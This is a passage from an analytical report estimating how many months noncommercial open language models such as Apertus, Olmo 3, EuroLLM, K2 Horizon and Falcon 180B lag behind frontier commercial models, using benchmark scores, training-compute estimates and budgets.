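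EuroLLM-22B lags further behind. Xu and colleagues measured 69.0% on MMLU and 71.8% on GSM8K. OpenAI had reported 70.0% and 57.1% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so EuroLLM falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If it was released in December 2025, it was 33 to 37 months behind.

Those numbers measure general ability, but a model can be three years behind on school arithmetic and have almost no lag on the task its developer cares about. EuroLLM's developers mainly focused on languages. Xu and colleagues compared translations of Swiss government texts in twelve language directions, using an automatic quality score. EuroLLM-22B was never more than 0.3 points below Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, and scored higher in four directions.

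### K2 Horizon

The largest exception among models that developers train themselves comes from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, which launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models from its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them on each token. MBZUAI described the whole family as fully open, but according to the notes accompanying the largest model, some of the material would be released later.

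IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares K2 Horizon with seven other models on 18 tests, mostly of office work, tool use, programming and science. K2 Horizon scored lower than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 14 of the 17 tests with results for both. The frontier passed GLM-5.2's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so K2 Horizon was probably at least nine and a half months behind the frontier at launch.

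A comparison through MiniMax M3 suggests that K2 Horizon was about 13 months behind the frontier, which is a rough upper limit on its lag. K2 Horizon beat MiniMax M3 on 10 of 18 tests, so the two are about equal. In June, Artificial Analysis gave MiniMax M3 the same score as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both CAISI and Epoch place near GPT-5, released in August 2025. These comparisons are approximate, but a direct comparison is consistent with them. K2 Horizon scored 87.3% on GPQA Diamond, and There's An AI For That lists 88.1% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

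IFM made this comparison itself, taking other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could. There is less independent evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points on the firm's updated index, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size. This confirms that K2 Horizon is strong for an open model, but not how long ago frontier models reached the same level.

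K2 Horizon differs most from Olmo 3.1 on agent tasks. It scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 77.9% for GLM-5.2 and 80.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Olmo 3.1's score of zero came from a different test, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. K2 Horizon's result still shows that a university institute can now train a model that does most of the command-line work that commercial open models do.

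### Models built on company weights

Some noncommercial models get much of their ability from a company's model. An institute can download a company's open-weight model and train it further, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Ai2's Tülu 3 405B, released in January 2025, is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Ai2's post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason). Closed models had passed Llama's level about seven months before Tülu 3's release, so Tülu 3 would have been only that far behind even if Ai2's work had added nothing.

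The lag of such a model has a simple upper limit. Let L be the company model's lag on the day of its release, and d the number of months the institute takes to publish its own version. If the extra training does no harm, then

lag of the new model ≤ L + d.

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier at launch. An institute that published an improved version three months later would be at most 7.4 months behind, regardless of what it could have built on its own.

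Chinese state laboratories are well placed to work this way because Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights. The clearest case is Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1, from July 2025. The laboratory took Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, added a component for reading images, and trained the combination on another five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. It reported that Intern-S1 scored 86.0% on AIME 2025 and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, up from 81.5% and 71.1% for the Qwen3 model it started from. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had reached those levels between December 2024 and January 2025, so Intern-S1 was six or seven months behind. That lag is much shorter than any estimate above for a model trained from scratch.

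Intern-S1 therefore disproves the idea that all noncommercial models lag by years. It does not show that Shanghai AI Laboratory could have got there without Alibaba, since most of the score was already in Qwen3. For an agreement the distinction matters less than it does for scientific credit, because the published model is equally capable either way. Where it does matter is in predicting what happens if the companies stop publishing weights, since the laboratory would then have to rely on its own training. (A trillion-parameter successor, Intern-S1-Pro, followed in 2026, so these figures describe the laboratory's position in mid-2025.)

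MBZUAI has built reasoning models both on another developer's model and on its own. When MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched the first K2 Think in September 2025, they said the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger. It was a post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For the second version, in January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) switched to its own base model, K2-V2, and called the result the first K2 Think to be open from end to end. Xu and colleagues measured this version at 74.6% on AIME 2025, a score o1 had beaten 13 months before. MBZUAI was still about as close to the frontier as Ai2 after it stopped building on Alibaba's model.

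The two groups aren't fully separate, because a model trained from scratch can still depend on companies' models. Ai2 trained Olmo 3's weights itself, but Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the Olmo team, explains that Ai2 distilled much of the post-training from other developers' open and closed models. In one stage, the team trained Olmo to prefer answers written by Qwen3 32B over answers from a much smaller Qwen model.

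### The estimates together

The table gives the lag on the day of release. The ranges come from matching a model on different tests or through different intermediate models, and they are not statistical confidence intervals. Any row could easily be off by several months.

| Model | Release | Starting point | Closed models used for the match | Lag (months) | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
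| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | o1, o3-mini | 6–7 | Developer's own scores |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | From scratch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Grok 3 | 10–18 | Leaves out agent tasks |
| EuroLLM-22B | December 2025 | From scratch | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 33–37 | Different test software |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | January 2026 | TII's Falcon-H1 | o3-mini | about 11 | One mathematics test |
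| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | MBZUAI's K2-V2 | o1 | about 13 | One mathematics test |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | July 2026 | Apertus 1.0 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25–40 | Different test software |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | MBZUAI's own training | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 9.5–13 | Matched through other open models |

The Falcon row is the weakest evidence. TII reported 83.1% on AIME 2025 for Falcon-H1R, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, and OpenAI's o3-mini had passed that score in January 2025. A model that small can do well at competition mathematics but contain much less knowledge of everything else, so Falcon-H1R's general lag is probably longer than 11 months.

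The Olmo row also leaves out agent tasks, which makes the lag look shorter than it would on a broad index. The Apertus and EuroLLM rows could overstate or understate the lag, because OpenAI and the Swiss team wrote their test prompts differently. Even so, no plausible correction would bring Apertus level with K2 Horizon, which scored 87.3% on GPQA Diamond, where Apertus scored not far above guessing.

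### Why comparisons by size mislead

The developers' own announcements make the lag look smaller, mostly because they compare models of equal size. According to Interconnects, Olmo 3's two reasoning models came within one or two points of the Qwen3 models of about the same size. Alibaba had trained the larger of those, Qwen3 32B, on about six times as many tokens as Ai2 used. This is impressive evidence about Ai2's methods, because holding the number of parameters fixed removes one big cause of differences in ability, and the remaining differences depend more on the quality of the data and the training. A user with a single graphics card also needs this kind of comparison.

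Olmo 3's parity with Qwen3 32B is weak evidence of how close it is to the frontier, because companies don't limit their best models to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 32B was already behind the best closed models when it came out in April 2025, almost seven months before Olmo 3. Olmo 3's lag behind the frontier was therefore those seven months plus Qwen3 32B's own lag. Similarly, *K2-V2* (2025) presents MBZUAI's 70-billion-parameter base model as a rival to the leading open-weight models of its size and better than Qwen2.5-72B, which was then 15 months old.

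The result of a size-matched comparison also depends on its date. Willison (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below GLM-5.2, which is about 28 times larger. A model that matched this Qwen would be fairly close to the frontier, whereas Olmo 3 matched the Qwen of similar size from 2025 and was still far from the frontier. MBZUAI's smaller K2 Horizon model, which has 32 billion parameters, did not match Qwen 3.8 27B. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, which lists an early-stage version of the model, reports that K2 Horizon scored 36.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.8% and 90.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B.

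Comparing fully open models only with each other also hides how far they lag behind the frontier. Ai2 called Olmo 3 32B the best open-source (meaning fully open) language model ever released, and MBZUAI made a similar claim for K2-V2 a month later. Either claim could be true even if every fully open model were a year or more behind the best commercial models.

### What the developers are aiming for

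Part of the lag is intentional. When Apertus 1.5 came out, the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) quoted Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Schlag said the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations can build on. Apertus is used for some jobs that don't need a frontier model. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and a Basel news outlet runs it on local machines to prepare a daily newsletter.

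The Swiss team also accepts limits that most companies don't. It trains only on openly available data, excludes material with restrictive licences, and respects website owners' requests to keep automated collectors out, even for pages collected before the request. Its emphasis on languages shows in the test results of the smaller Apertus 1.5, which has eight billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found that this model trailed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on English knowledge but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. It also beat Qwen3.5-9B on all three tests of following precise instructions.

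Ai2's priorities go beyond chatbots. Its announcements from August to November 2026 cover robot learning, climate models, satellite images and cancer research. In the same period, it also introduced new software for training large language models that use only some of their parameters on each token, so it has not given up on scale.

But the developers also say they want more capability than they have. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones and that Apertus exists to close this gap. That is hard to reconcile with Schlag's statement unless Apertus is meant to catch up with other open models rather than the frontier. *K2-V2* argues that a weak model is of limited use even for research, because experiments on reasoning reveal little when the model can barely reason. Interconnects describes Ai2's plans for larger models as what one would expect from a lab becoming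 a frontier lab. So developers' choices explain some of the lag, especially for Apertus and EuroLLM, but they are a poor explanation for Ai2 and an even poorer one for MBZUAI.

The distinction affects how long the lag will last. A developer that lags because it chose other goals could change them, perhaps quickly if a government decided it needed a stronger national model. A developer that lags because it lacks computers needs someone to pay for them. A change of policy would remove limits on training data, but more money would not.

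### How well the first premise holds

Premise 1 is correct for most of the developers here. The European public projects were two to more than three years behind the frontier when they released their latest models. Ai2 was about a year or a year and a half behind when it released what appears to still be its latest model.

A group's lag, however, depends on its best member. The best model that a noncommercial developer trained itself is K2 Horizon, which lags the frontier by roughly ten to thirteen months. The frontier had passed the level of Kimi K3, a leading commercial open model, six months before K2 Horizon's launch. On these figures, being noncommercial added three and a half to seven months to the lag of open models in general. If models built on company weights also count, the noncommercial lag is shorter, perhaps half a year in the case of Intern-S1.

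The estimated lag of ten to thirteen months depends on one university institute, MBZUAI, and most of the evidence comes from the institute's own tests. If MBZUAI stopped publishing, the estimate for self-trained models would rise to about two years within months. The figure is therefore an unreliable description of noncommercial developers in general, but it is still the right one for testing an argument that allows no exceptions.

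The evidence is weakest on the skills that agreements are about, because the CAISI and UK AISI cyber tests covered only companies' models. Xu and colleagues included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Before post-training, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 55.9%, Olmo 3 32B 60.5% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B 70.0%. This fits the general pattern of noncommercial models trailing a commercial open model of similar or smaller size, but answering exam questions is very different from carrying out an attack. K2 Horizon was not in that comparison, and its results on command-line work make it the noncommercial model that most needs a proper cyber test.

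## Falcon 180B and earlier moments near the frontier

On 6 September 2023, TII, the noncommercial state institute in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B and let anyone who accepted the licence download the weights. TII claimed the model was one of the three best language models in the world. If that was right, premise 1 had already failed once. Premise 2 would also be in doubt, since it assumes that noncommercial developers can't pay for enough computing power to catch up.

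### The training run

Falcon 180B is a dense model with 180 billion parameters. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, so its training compute was roughly

6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), the developers' own paper, reports a matching total of 43,500 petaflop-days, or about 3.76 × 10²⁴ operations. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

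TII rented up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 processors from Amazon, for a total of about 7 million GPU hours according to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023). That total is plausible because it implies that each chip performed about 150 trillion useful operations a second, a little under half of its rated maximum, which is normal for a large training run. Training would have taken 71 days with all 4,096 chips running together.

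The connections between the rented machines were slow by supercomputer standards, and each chip had only 40 gigabytes of memory. Training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software has to store the weights, the planned adjustments to them and several running averages. For Falcon 180B that comes to 3,600 gigabytes, or the memory of 90 chips. TII's engineers spread each copy of the model over 64 chips and trained 64 copies at once on different text. Dividing most of this stored data among the copies cut the memory needed for each one to 765 gigabytes.

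Meta's Llama 2 70B, the leading open-weight model that summer, took an estimated 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, so Falcon 180B used nearly five times as much. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about five and a half times Falcon's total. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, at 3.9 × 10²⁴, almost the same as Falcon, but marks the figure as speculative. The Falcon team believed that Google's PaLM 2 Large had twice as many parameters as their model and was trained on a similar amount of text, which would mean about twice the compute.

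Falcon 180B was plausibly among the top three or four models in compute when it was released. It came out less than six months after GPT-4, and no model in Epoch's table released before GPT-4 used as much compute as Falcon.

### The claims of September 2023

TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) announced that Falcon 180B ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open pretrained models. TII placed it just behind the closed model GPT-4 and level with PaLM 2 Large, the closed model that then powered Google's chatbot Bard. The paper that followed in November described Falcon 180B as, "to our knowledge", one of the three best language models in the world.

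The leaderboard result was accurate but narrow. Falcon 180B was only just ahead of Llama 2, despite all the extra compute.

The comparison with PaLM 2 Large used a set of language tests that go back to GPT-3, such as completing everyday stories and working out what a pronoun refers to. Falcon averaged 77.1%, or 99.5% of PaLM 2 Large's score of 77.5%. But these tests barely separate strong models from weaker ones. Even Google's original PaLM, from April 2022, averaged 73.1%, or 94% of PaLM 2 Large's score.

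The difference was bigger on harder tests. The first three rows below come from the set of tests on which Almazrouei and colleagues placed Falcon between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last row is a programming test from elsewhere in the same paper.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 81.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.5% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
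| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1% | 35.4% | 67.0% |

Falcon almost matched GPT-4 at resolving pronouns, but it was level with GPT-3.5 on exam questions and clearly worse at programming. Only about 3% of its training text was code, and the team later recommended using much more.

The results also did not include Anthropic's models. Claude 2 had been available for eight weeks when Falcon 180B came out, so even a tie with PaLM 2 Large would not have shown that Falcon 180B ranked third.

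### Epoch AI's later scores

The ECI allows a comparison that TII did not design. The table shows Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, with their intervals, beside scores from a later edition of the index.

| Model | Release | ECI, May 2026 | ECI, later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) | 122 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 (116.0–126.7) | 117 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | July 2023 | 116.4 (113.7–119.5) | 110 |
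| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.1 (109.1–116.8) | 106 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 112.9 (108.8–121.5) | 106 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 111.1 (106.8–117.3) | 107 |

Falcon 180B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are too close to rank. Falcon is last of the three in the May scores and first in the later ones. It trails GPT-4 by about 15 points in both sets of scores, and the two models' intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* places the model sixth among the 23 on the index that were out by its release date.

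Several features of the index could be unfair to Falcon. Epoch scored the base model, which TII's *Falcon-180B* describes as raw and in need of further training for most uses, whereas GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had all gone through post-training. Stable Beluga 2 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It is a version of Llama 2 70B that the company Stability AI trained further, and it scores three or four points above Llama 2. Four extra points would put Falcon 180B at 115 in the May edition, still 11 points short of GPT-4 and about four short of Claude 2. (Llama 2's own score draws partly on its chat version, so a raw model might gain more.)

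The wording of the test prompts probably lowered Falcon's scores somewhat too. Almazrouei and colleagues found that listing the answer choices in the prompt raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 63.7% to 83.5%. Epoch lists 68% for Falcon on this test, which matches a result TII obtained without listing the choices, and 86% for Stable Beluga 2. If Stable Beluga 2 was tested with the choices listed, the index understates Falcon's relative performance.

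Other gaps in the data favor Falcon. Its score draws on older tests of language, science, arithmetic and general knowledge. None of them tests programming, which Falcon would have done badly on. On some of the tests, nearly every good model gets about the same result. Falcon's 87% on WinoGrande, for example, is two points below the best score Epoch has recorded. The most informative results are probably those on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 scored 92%.

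None of these biases looks large enough to close a 15-point gap. Falcon 180B was near the frontier in compute and at or near the top of the open base models, but its overall ability was roughly that of GPT-3.5.

Falcon's lag in months was still short. It was released nine months after the first ChatGPT, which GPT-3.5 powered, came out in November 2022, and less than six months after GPT-4 passed its level. That lag of six to nine months is shorter than the estimate for K2 Horizon. But Falcon's score gap was wider than that of any record-setting open model from DeepSeek-V2 to Kimi K3, because GPT-4 was such a large jump.

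Open models took much longer to close the remaining gap with GPT-4. In the later edition of the index, Meta's Llama 3 70B came within a point of GPT-4 in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* shows Alibaba's Qwen2-72B level with GPT-4. Qwen2-72B came out in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4 and nine months after Falcon 180B.

### The models that overtook it

Falcon 180B kept its position among open models for about eight weeks. In late September 2023, Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters. The two models are level in Epoch's May scores, but Falcon is four points ahead in the later edition. Qwen-14B, which Alibaba released a day after Mistral 7B, is also about level with Falcon in the May scores.

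Yi-34B, released by the Chinese company 01.AI on 2 November, was the first model to clearly overtake Falcon. It scored 117.4 in the May edition, six points above Falcon, and used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth as much compute. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B followed in December with 117.7, also using a fraction of Falcon's compute. Companies built both models, so the lead in open models returned to commercial developers.

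Falcon 180B was also awkward to run. TII recommended at least 400 gigabytes of memory, which means a server with eight high-end chips. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) argued that this undercut a main advantage of open models, that people can run them on their own hardware. The memory requirement was less of an obstacle for anyone willing to rent such a server by the hour.

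TII's next general model was much smaller. Falcon 2 11B, from May 2024, has 11 billion parameters and used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of Falcon 180B's compute. It scored 109.1, only two points less than its predecessor. But the frontier had moved on, so the score gap had grown from 15 points to almost 19. (TII signed the Seoul commitments that same month.)

The switch to smaller models does not necessarily mean that TII had run out of money. Almazrouei and colleagues had already listed Falcon 180B's size among its limitations. Running a widely used model can cost more than training it, and outside developers find small models easier to adapt. The researchers recommended training future models on more text. Falcon 2 11B fits that advice, since its compute implies about 5.5 trillion training tokens, or 500 per parameter, compared with 19 for Falcon 180B. TII was still releasing small models,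 such as Falcon-H1R, in January 2026.

These were reasonable choices for an institute that wanted people to use its models, but they moved TII away from the frontier. The best closed models of 2024 came from far larger training runs, and TII's small, efficient models could not match them.

### BLOOM and the attempts to match GPT-3

Noncommercial developers had come close to the frontier in training compute before. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights. EleutherAI tried to match it and reached 20 billion parameters with GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³.

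The BigScience research collaboration released BLOOM in July 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and used slightly more training compute, 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Noncommercial developers therefore took 25 months to match GPT-3's scale.

The leading companies had not been that far ahead for the whole 25 months. Few developers trained anything much bigger than GPT-3 until October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, trained with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. BLOOM's lag in compute was only about nine months, measured from the first model in Epoch's table that used more compute than BLOOM. By the time BLOOM appeared, however, Google had trained PaLM with seven times as much compute, and Meta had published the weights of OPT-175B, which used slightly more compute than BLOOM.

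BLOOM has no ECI score, so its ability is harder to place. Almazrouei and colleagues, the Falcon team, compared many open models and GPT-3 on the average of six language tests, all run with the same software. The BLOOM models stood out for scoring below others trained with similar compute. The team suggested two causes, a cautious design choice and the large share of training text in languages other than English. BigScience included that text because it wanted a multilingual model, but the tests were in English.

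In both cases, a noncommercial developer came within a factor of ten of the compute used in the largest training runs of the day, but got less measured ability out of its compute than the leading companies did.

### What made these runs possible

Falcon 180B depended on a single funder. TII belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, so it did not have to assemble a consortium or win a series of research grants. Its engineers began writing the training software in August 2022, started training the first Falcon models that December and released the 180-billion-parameter model nine months later. TII's statements do not include the budget. At an assumed price of $2 to $4 per GPU hour, the final run would have cost between $14 million and $28 million, before salaries and experiments.

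TII could move this quickly because it rented its computing cluster. An institute that builds its own supercomputer has to order the chips and find the electricity well in advance, while TII could enlarge its cluster as the work went on. Renting also made extra work for the engineers. Amazon assigned them different, unidentified machines after each restart, so they had to write tests to find faulty chips before training could resume.

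Published research also helped the team, which took most of the model's design from Google's PaLM paper and followed DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Almazrouei and colleagues complained that developers had since largely stopped documenting their best models. A newcomer in 2022 could copy much of the recent frontier from papers, but this was already becoming harder by the time Falcon 180B came out.

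Falcon also benefited from a pause at the frontier. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. TII had settled most of Falcon's design by December 2022, but it lost little ground to the leaders in the months before Falcon's release because no model passed GPT-4. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer would lose more than 10 points to the frontier in nine months between design and release. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

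Approaching the frontier also took less compute then than it did later. Falcon 180B's training compute was within a factor of six of GPT-4's. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 130 times Falcon's total. Getting equally close to Grok 4 would therefore have taken more than 20 times Falcon's compute.

### How much one case can prove

At least one noncommercial developer has been able to afford frontier-scale compute. In 2023, a state institute trained Falcon 180B without needing sales or its own data center. Anyone who defends premise 2 has to argue that conditions have changed since then, as the figures for Grok 4 suggest.

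Falcon 180B is also evidence that compute alone does not explain the lag. Almazrouei and colleagues attributed most of GPT-4's advantage to its larger training budget. But Falcon 180B scored about the same as Llama 2 despite using nearly five times the compute, and if Epoch's guess about Claude 2's compute is right, Claude 2 scored 8 to 10 points higher than Falcon with a similar amount. Falcon's missing post-training explains part of that difference. The rest probably came from training data and experience, which a government cannot rent the way it can rent compute. A funder who repeated TII's decision could therefore get another model that is well behind the frontier in ability despite being trained with near-frontier compute.

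Falcon 180B is a single case, so it cannot show how often such attempts happen or how likely the next one is to succeed. People remember it because it was unusual, and TII did not follow it with another model of that scale in 2024. But it does show how little warning there might be. TII went from its first training software to one of the largest known training runs in about 13 months. A forecast based on its earlier models would have missed this, since Falcon 40B, released only that spring, used about a sixteenth as much compute.

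## What noncommercial developers spend on compute, and how much that explains

Budgets don't fully explain the lag, although Premise 2 gives them as the cause. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus 70B with slightly more compute than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, but even the updated Apertus 1.5 was at least two years behind the frontier when it came out.

### The budgets

Most of the support for Apertus came as machine time. According to EPFL, the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS gave over 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and to models for particular fields. The ETH Board, which oversees EPFL and ETH Zurich, and partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom also contributed. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, so 10 million hours would occupy all of them for 39 days. At $2 an hour, the price Ai2 uses in its accounts, that time would cost $20 million.

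The final run of Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU hours, or $12 million at that price. EPFL calls this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. Repeating the run with the system already set up would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, or 8.8 million GPU hours.

Ai2 spent far less on Olmo 3 32B. According to the Olmo Team's *Olmo 3* (2025), the work took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including about nine days of post-training. That comes to 1.4 million GPU hours, or $2.75 million. Ai2 then produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This took another 21 days on 224 chips and added about $226,000.

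Ai2 has more money now. In August 2025 it won $152 million for its Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project, with $77 million from Nvidia and $75 million from the US National Science Foundation. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's first machines, built on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, were running.

At $2 an hour, the $152 million award would rent 76 million H100 hours, enough for 55 runs like Olmo 3 32B. A single run would get far less, because the award also supports image, video and scientific models, and because exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, by Ai2's estimate. If Ai2 spent the remaining 18% of the money on one final run, it could afford about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 14 times the compute of Olmo 3 32B but less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That figure would be higher with newer chips and lower after salaries.

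EuroLLM also depends on grants of machine time. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, gave the project access to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, where it used about 400 H100 chips for training. Training a model with 22 billion parameters on about four trillion tokens takes roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for Apertus 70B. Renting that much compute would cost about $1 million.

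The size of Shanghai AI Laboratory's training runs gives a better idea of its spending than any published budget. The lab started Intern-S1 from Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, and trained it on another five trillion tokens. The extra training therefore took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a little over $1 million of machine time. Epoch AI puts the training compute for the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Alibaba paid for most of the compute behind Intern-S1.

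### What companies spend

Some companies train strong models for less than the Swiss run would cost. DeepSeek priced the final run of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, less than half the $12 million for Apertus 70B. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, about a third of the hours Apertus took.

Frontier training runs are much larger. Ai2 and the Swiss team both got roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁸ useful operations out of each GPU hour. At that rate and $2 an hour, Epoch AI's speculative compute estimates imply training costs of about $120 million for GPT-5 and $900 million for xAI's Grok 4. Companies probably pay less per operation, but the gap is far too wide for lower prices to close.

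Final training runs are only part of what a company spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. That one year of spending is more than 30 times Ai2's whole award. The figure for 2026 is almost certainly higher, given how much frontier training has grown since then.

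So noncommercial developers can match the compute used in the final training runs of the leading Chinese open models, but not those of the frontier companies. They are furthest behind in how much they can spend on research overall.

### Training compute compared

For dense models, the rule from the start of this report gives

Olmo 3 32B: 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 5.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus 70B: 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

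The Swiss team's more detailed count for Apertus is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The table uses the simple rule wherever possible so that the models are comparable. For sparse models, only the active parameters count.

| Model | Developer | Release | Design | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | EuroLLM consortium | December 2025 | Dense | 5 × 10²³ | Rule, approximate token count |
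| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | Dense | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Rule |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Sparse | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Rule |
| Falcon-H1 34B | TII | May 2025 | Dense | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Rule |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Sparse | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "likely" |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | Sparse | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "likely" |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | Dense | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Rule |
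| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | September 2025 | Dense | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Rule |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Undisclosed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, **speculative** |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, **speculative** |

The token count for Falcon-H1 comes from *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which also lists 4,096 H100 chips for the model. TII therefore used almost as much compute on Falcon-H1 in 2025 as it had on Falcon 180B, though the newer model has far fewer parameters.

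Apertus used almost twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and about 9% more than Kimi K2.5. K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's scale, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Apertus 1.5 was 25 to 40 months behind the frontier at release, while Olmo 3.1 was 10 to 18 months behind with less than a fifth of Apertus's compute.

The figures do not all cover the same stages of training. The simple rule leaves out most post-training, while Epoch's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 probably include some of it. DeepSeek built V3.2 on the V3 line, and the difference in compute between the two is 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Olmo 3 32B's pretraining used. Later training can therefore take substantial compute. But even if the table understated the compute behind the Chinese models by a third, they would still have far more ability per operation than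 Apertus.

### Apertus and K2-V2

MBZUAI's K2-V2 is a useful comparison for Apertus because both are dense models with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. *K2-V2* reports 12.25 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 2.7 trillion of mid-training, a stage that uses more specialised text, for a total of almost 15 trillion. A difference in ability between the two models therefore can't come from their size, the compute used in their main training, or a dense versus sparse design.

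The Olmo Team ran both models through Ai2's own tests, with these results:

| Test | Stage | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | Before post-training | 39.7 | 72.9 |
| Programming, average | Before post-training | 23.3 | 38.4 |
| Science exam questions, average | Before post-training | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Open-ended questions, average | Before post-training | 75.0 | 75.6 |
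| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | After post-training | 0.1 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | After post-training | 9.7 | 78.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | After post-training | 70.2 | 88.4 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | After post-training | 33.6 | 32.2 |

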